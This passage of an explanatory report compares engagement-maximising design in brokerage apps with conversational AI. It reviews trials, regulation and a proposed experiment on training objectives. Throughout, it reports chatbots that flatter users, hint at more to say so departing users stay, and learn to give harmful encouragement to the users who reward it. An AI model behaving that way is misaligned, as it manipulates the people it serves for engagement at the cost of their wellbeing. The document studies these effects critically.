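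where S is the model's score with those inputs. For example, suppose a model scores how strongly to prompt a customer to trade. The score is 10 with no information, 30 if it knows only that a stock has jumped, 20 if it knows only that the customer often trades at night, and 60 if it knows both. The jump gets a value of 30 and the night trading gets 20, which together account for the rise from 10 to 60.

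The customer would learn that night trading had influenced the prompt, which is useful. But the calculation explains only the inputs, so it wouldn't reveal that the broker had trained the model to produce as many trades as possible. In the experiment with two index funds, disclosing the bank's interest didn't protect people either. Cielak's proposal would be easier than a ban to combine with existing products, and regulators could use the same information to decide which models to inspect.

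Ontario's regulator has inspected brokers under its existing rules. According to Mondo Visione's *Ontario Securities Commission Releases Findings On Digital Engagement Practices In Online Investing* (2025), staff found some helpful features, such as tools for tracking savings goals. They raised concerns where firms used features to drive further trading or lacked adequate policies, and told those firms what they had to do. The review wasn't specifically about AI, but inspectors can ask for things customers never see, such as an AI assistant's standing instructions and the results used to choose between versions of it.

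Britain's Consumer Duty requires firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm, support customers in pursuing their financial objectives and monitor the results customers get. These requirements apply whether a person, a notification or an AI agent prompts the trade, so the regulator doesn't need to define predictive technology. But it is difficult to decide what counts as a good result when a customer has asked an agent to take risks. A broker could begin by recording the customer's goal before the agent starts trading, then checking what the agent bought and how much the customer paid in costs.

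## Which trading-app findings carry over to conversational AI

A chatbot inside a brokerage app can lead straight to a trade, so evidence about trading applies to it directly. Most conversations with AI are about something else, such as an essay, a rash or a quarrel with a sister, and no account balance records how they turn out. The trading evidence points to harm from these conversations only if four conditions hold:

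1. The company gains when people use the product more.
2. Changes in design can raise use.
3. The extra use costs users more than it gives them.
4. Users can't easily see that cost.

A company has no reason to encourage extra use if it gains nothing from it, and encouragement fails if design doesn't affect how much people use the product. If the extra use is worth having, encouraging it helps people. People who can see that they are losing out can stop, as the users do in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

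A broker that sells contracts for difference (CFDs) comes close to meeting all four conditions. It earns money from trades, messages can lead its customers to use more leverage, most of its customers lose money, and some traders seem not to keep track of their losses.

How much an AI company gains from engagement depends on how it charges. Advertising and commissions reward every extra message, while a flat subscription rewards regular visits but not long ones. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that usage-based pricing and retention goals both favour quick, pleasant exchanges, partly because companies rarely measure longer-term results.

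The evidence that design can raise use is strong. Meta's AI characters became more engaging in seven of eight live tests. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) report a newer test of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a new version on a mix of 26 signals from users' behaviour, such as coming back, showing appreciation or gaining an insight, and compared it with the existing version for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who came back the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who came back a week later by 2.60.

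Harm is harder to see in a chatbot than in a trading app, which shows users their balance. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, but they ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people, and nothing on the screen linked that to the chatbot.

Whether extra use costs people anything is the most doubtful condition, and several of the verdicts below depend on it.

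| Finding from trading apps | Verdict for conversational AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts raise use | Likely to carry over | People receive them on the same phones |
| Small rewards change behaviour | Likely to carry over | Rewards work outside trading too, and a chatbot can give praise for free |
| People respond very differently | Likely to carry over | Chatbot trials also find uneven effects |
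| Self-selection distorts simple comparisons | Likely to carry over | People choose their chatbots and how much to use them |
| Moving people to a riskier product can matter more than extra activity | Plausible | Emotional conversations seem riskier than practical ones |
| More use brings more loss | Doubtful | A longer conversation may be help |
| One feature raises activity by 5–39% | Doubtful | The same change can have opposite effects on two products |
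| Herding pushes prices up, and late buyers lose | Different in kind | Conversations have no shared price |

### Findings that are likely to carry over

The finding about prompts depends only on the second condition, that design can raise use. Chatbot messages appear on the same lock screen as broker messages. The CFD broker in the study by Arnold and colleagues sent about 71 messages for each extra trade, but answering a chatbot takes less commitment than opening a leveraged position, so a chatbot's messages might work more often. The best chatbot evidence is about prompts to stay rather than to return. When a companion chatbot answered a goodbye by hinting that it had one more thing to say, people stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16.

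Small rewards also seem to work outside trading. Ontario's volunteers made 39% more trades when they earned points worth a fraction of a cent, and log-ins to an American banking app fell by a fifth when the app stopped offering prize wheels and raffles.

A chatbot can reward users through what it says. Zhu and colleagues simulated conversations in which a program chose among several replies. Choosing the replies that users were most likely to agree with raised predicted return visits almost as much as choosing by the full mix of 26 signals. Choosing replies linked to therapeutic progress raised them much less. The users and their return visits were simulated, and the researchers trust the ranking of these effects but not their sizes.

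Trading features affect some people far more than others. In the British experiment, a leaderboard raised trading by about 28% among people who knew little about finance and by 1% among everyone else. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but how many minutes a day they had used it made no difference. Researchers therefore can't tell much about who is vulnerable to a chatbot from who is vulnerable to a leaderboard, and will have to study each kind of product separately.

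Self-selection can bias studies of any product that people choose for themselves. With trading apps, it tends to make design look more harmful than it is, because keen traders pick the apps with the most features. With chatbots, it can make use look either more harmful or more helpful than it is. In *Living with AI Companions*, sustained heavier use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. But *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of Ash, found that people who used it on more days and for more minutes were functioning better after four weeks, even after adjusting for how they had started. Use explained only about 0.6–2.2% of the remaining differences between them.

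Neither study assigned anyone to use a chatbot more, so both patterns could reflect who chose to use it. The 70% share that self-selection explained in the confetti experiment can't be used to correct either result, because it comes from a different product and measure.

### A riskier kind of conversation

In the estimate for trading apps, moving 1.4% of customers into CFDs cost as much as all the extra trading caused by points with a prize draw. The equivalent for a general assistant might be moving someone from practical questions to companionship.

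The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to this comparison. For every 23 users, a relationship-seeking chatbot led one extra person to want it more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it did so for one in every 11. A company that counted only messages would miss this shift, just as a broker that counted only trades would not notice when a customer took a first CFD position.

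The comparison is limited because most people who trade CFDs lose money, while an emotional conversation can be what someone needs. Kirk and colleagues found only a small average disadvantage from emotional topics compared with political ones, and it may have arisen because the political conversations did people some good.

### Does more use mean more harm?

Every trade costs money. A conversation takes time, but it may also save time or do some good, so extra use can help or harm the user. Suppose a new feature leads someone to have ten more conversations a month. If six of them save 20 minutes each and four waste 20 minutes each, the user gains 40 minutes. If six waste time and four save it, the user loses 40 minutes. The company would record ten extra conversations in both cases.

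Two large experiments found opposite effects. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes one of them, in which some French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 people took part and that those talking to AI rated the conversations as enjoyable, so users might not notice this kind of harm.

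Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, studied 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress. Six months of access to an AI-powered mental-health app improved their mental health by 0.3 standard deviations. The women also slept better and missed less work, and the researchers found no evidence of harm.

The two results are compatible because the studies differed in whom they recruited and what they offered. The women in Mexico were already distressed and received an app built to treat distress, while the French participants came from a broader population and used whichever tool they liked. The French participants were also asked to have conversations that many might never have wanted. Their experiment shows what happens when personal use of AI rises, but people drawn in by an engaging design might react differently.

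In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the heaviest daily users of ChatGPT did not gain the most from giving it up, which also counts against the idea that each minute with an assistant does a little damage. But everyone in the study used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and participants estimated their own use.

The percentage effects from trading experiments carry over even less well to conversational AI. They come mostly from short games with play money or tiny stakes, and they measure the number of trades. Even among social networks, the same change can have opposite effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, mostly by promoting more constructive or informative posts. Average use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32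 on X.

### Herding and shared advice

When thousands of Robinhood users bought the same small company's shares, each purchase helped raise the price for the next buyer, and late buyers lost money when the price fell. This price effect doesn't arise when a million people ask a chatbot how to apologise to a friend and receive the same advice, because their apologies don't affect a shared price.

The risk from similar advice is that everyone receives the same mistake. Suppose a million people ask a question, and each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 people get a harmful answer, and the total rarely varies by more than a few hundred. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 99% chance that it harms nobody and a 1% chance that all million people get a harmful answer. Both cases average 10,000 harmful answers, but only the second carries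 a realistic risk of disaster. However, a developer may find one shared mistake more easily than 10,000 separate ones.

Chatbot users can still affect other people in ways unrelated to price. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT rather than a colleague may deprive them both of a conversation. Something close to herding also reappears when people compete for the same thing, such as a cheap flight or shares in a small company.

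### Twitter's feed as a check

Social media is a third case for testing whether extra engagement gives people what they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

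The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Yet people wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than the newest tweets, and wanted the political tweets it chose less. Twitter earned most of its money from advertising, so it gained from the extra time. The design clearly raised use, but how much it harmed users is less certain, because Milli and colleagues surveyed people about individual tweets at a single time, and their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general.

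A later study of 715 X users supports the same conclusion. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that researchers compared the posts in users' feeds with the users' answers to a survey of personal values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely than others to appear in the engagement-based feed.

Neither study shows lasting harm. The closest test, a six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, found no effect on well-being from changing people's feeds. Participants reported slightly fewer good experiences, although they became a little less hostile to the other political party. The social media evidence therefore supports the claim that engagement is a poor guide to what people want, but gives much less support to the claim that optimising for it makes their lives worse.

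Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets by what people said they wanted. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this reduced anger, partisanship and political hostility. But the tweets became less partisan mainly because fewer came from the other political side, and less hostile mainly because fewer attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking chatbot users what they want has a similar weakness, because when Ibrahim and colleagues let people pick a chatbot, most chose the flattering one. A company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings instead of return visits could still teach it to flatter.

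### Why AI could be worse

A chatbot can adapt to each person, while a list of fast-moving stocks is the same for everyone. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement only to the 2% of users who rewarded it. But more personal information doesn't always make a chatbot more engaging. Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots access to each user's earlier conversations. Users scored these chatbots' memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others, but the access made no difference to how engaging they found them.

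Most trading features only change the setting in which people decide, but a chatbot also writes the advice. Robinhood's list could show someone a stock, but they still had to find a reason to buy it. A chatbot can suggest the purchase, give the reason and answer objections. It can also influence whether the user asks anyone else. In an experiment with 592 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough. They also expected a friend, relative or partner to take more effort to understand them. Both effects were small, about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation.

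A trading app mainly puts money at risk, and someone who buys shares without borrowing can't lose more than they paid. People use AI in almost every part of life, so an assistant may affect their work, health and friendships. No single measure covers all of these, and a gain in one can hide a loss in another. For example, someone may finish their work faster with AI and see less of their colleagues as a result.

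### Why AI could be better

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a request or slow a conversation down. It can also be more selective than a broker that adds a pause before every order, by suggesting one only when a user seems upset or has been repeating themselves for an hour. The company may not lose many users in the long run by doing this. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to like the colder, more formal chatbots more over the month, although they still found the relationship-seeking ones slightly more engaging at the end.

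Users can also question a chatbot, which they can't do with a badge in a trading app. They can ask for the best argument against its advice, request sources or tell it to stop flattering them. This protection is limited because the model that gave the advice also writes the answer, and someone who enjoys agreement may never ask. But a user can put the same question to a rival company's model in a few seconds.

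A flat subscription gives a company less reason to lengthen conversations. But the company still needs people to renew, so it may try to make them feel they can't do without the product.

### The case against the analogy

Critics of the analogy can argue that trading is an unfair comparison because its losses are built in. Before costs, some investors can beat the market only if others fall behind it, so active traders as a group must do worse than the market after costs. Conversation has no such constraint, since a student can understand algebra better without making anyone else understand it less. Using a trading app as the model for a chatbot therefore assumes much of the harm that needs proving. A library or a physiotherapist's exercise app might be a fairer comparison.

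Some of the evidence supports this view. The Mexican women benefited from their app. American students in the trial by Cachia and colleagues used Flourish on about 3.5 days a week, more than the two required, and their mood improved. A regulator who treated that extra use as a warning sign would have discouraged students from using an app that was helping them.

An opinion article in the Miami Herald replies to a similar objection about social media by arguing that the business model matters more than the technology. This is only partly convincing, because a business model can show that a company gains from more use, but not that the use hurts anyone. Television channels and novelists also want people to keep watching or reading.

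A better reply is that the analogy can hold even if some extra conversations are harmless. In trading, a notification can persuade one customer to buy an index fund and another to open a CFD position, and each counts as a success if the measure is the number of trades. Similarly, a student who is learning and one who has stopped trying may return to a chatbot equally often. The objection refutes the claim that heavy chatbot use is harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that engagement is a safe target for training.

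### A trial of the training objective

To find out whether training for engagement harms people, a company could randomly assign users to versions of a chatbot that differ only in their training objective, then follow their welfare for at least six months. It would start with one model and train three versions:

1. One learns from whether people keep chatting and come back.
2. One learns from whether people, asked a week later, think the conversation was worth their time.
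3. One learns only from trained reviewers' judgements of accuracy and helpfulness.

All three versions would have the same safety training, price and notifications. Neither the users nor the analysts would know who had which version. Unlike in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users would decide how much to talk, because extra use is one of the effects to be measured.

A second random split could limit half of each group to, say, 20 minutes a day. If the engagement-trained version left people worse off only when their use was unlimited, extra use would be the likely cause. If it left them worse off with or without the limit, the cause would more likely be what the chatbot wrote. If people used it more and were better off, much of the worry about engagement would be misplaced, at least for that product.

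The researchers should measure loneliness, mood, sleep and time with other people. They should also ask about each person's goals at the start and check later for progress towards them. At the end, they could offer everyone a free switch to another version, which would show whether people stood by their earlier choices.

The measurements should come from outside the conversations, because users who express less distress may not be feeling better. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded agreement in their simulations, users expressed less distress but also wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that the users were disclosing less.

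Six months would allow the novelty to wear off. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a change in a feed. They also struggled to keep participants, receiving 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 (22% as many) to their last. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, so at the same response rate the trial would need to start with about 28,000 per group. Paying people to answer, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, would be better than recruiting more.

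An average could still hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose one version raised the share of users whose mental health got much worse from 1% to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p to q, each group needs about

n = 2.8² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

people, or about 7,700 here. That is more than the 6,300 needed to detect the small average effect, so a trial meant to detect both should plan for the larger number. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counted as getting much worse.

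The main ethical objection to the trial is that it might expose people to a chatbot its designers expect to be harmful. Zhu and colleagues refused to test their single-signal versions on real users because their simulations suggested that some would encourage rumination and others would lead people to disclose less. A company that already trains its chatbot for engagement could avoid much of this problem by moving a random group of users to a version without that training. Nobody would face more engagement pressure than before, and the company could stop the trial early if either group did clearly worse.

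Researchers outside the companies could run a smaller version. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed with a newest-first feed and a more diverse one, and surveyed participants weekly for two months. A university could run a similar experiment by having a freely available language model write several replies and choosing one, as Chai does. Each group of participants could get a different rule for choosing the reply, without the university having to train a new chatbot or ask any company for permission.
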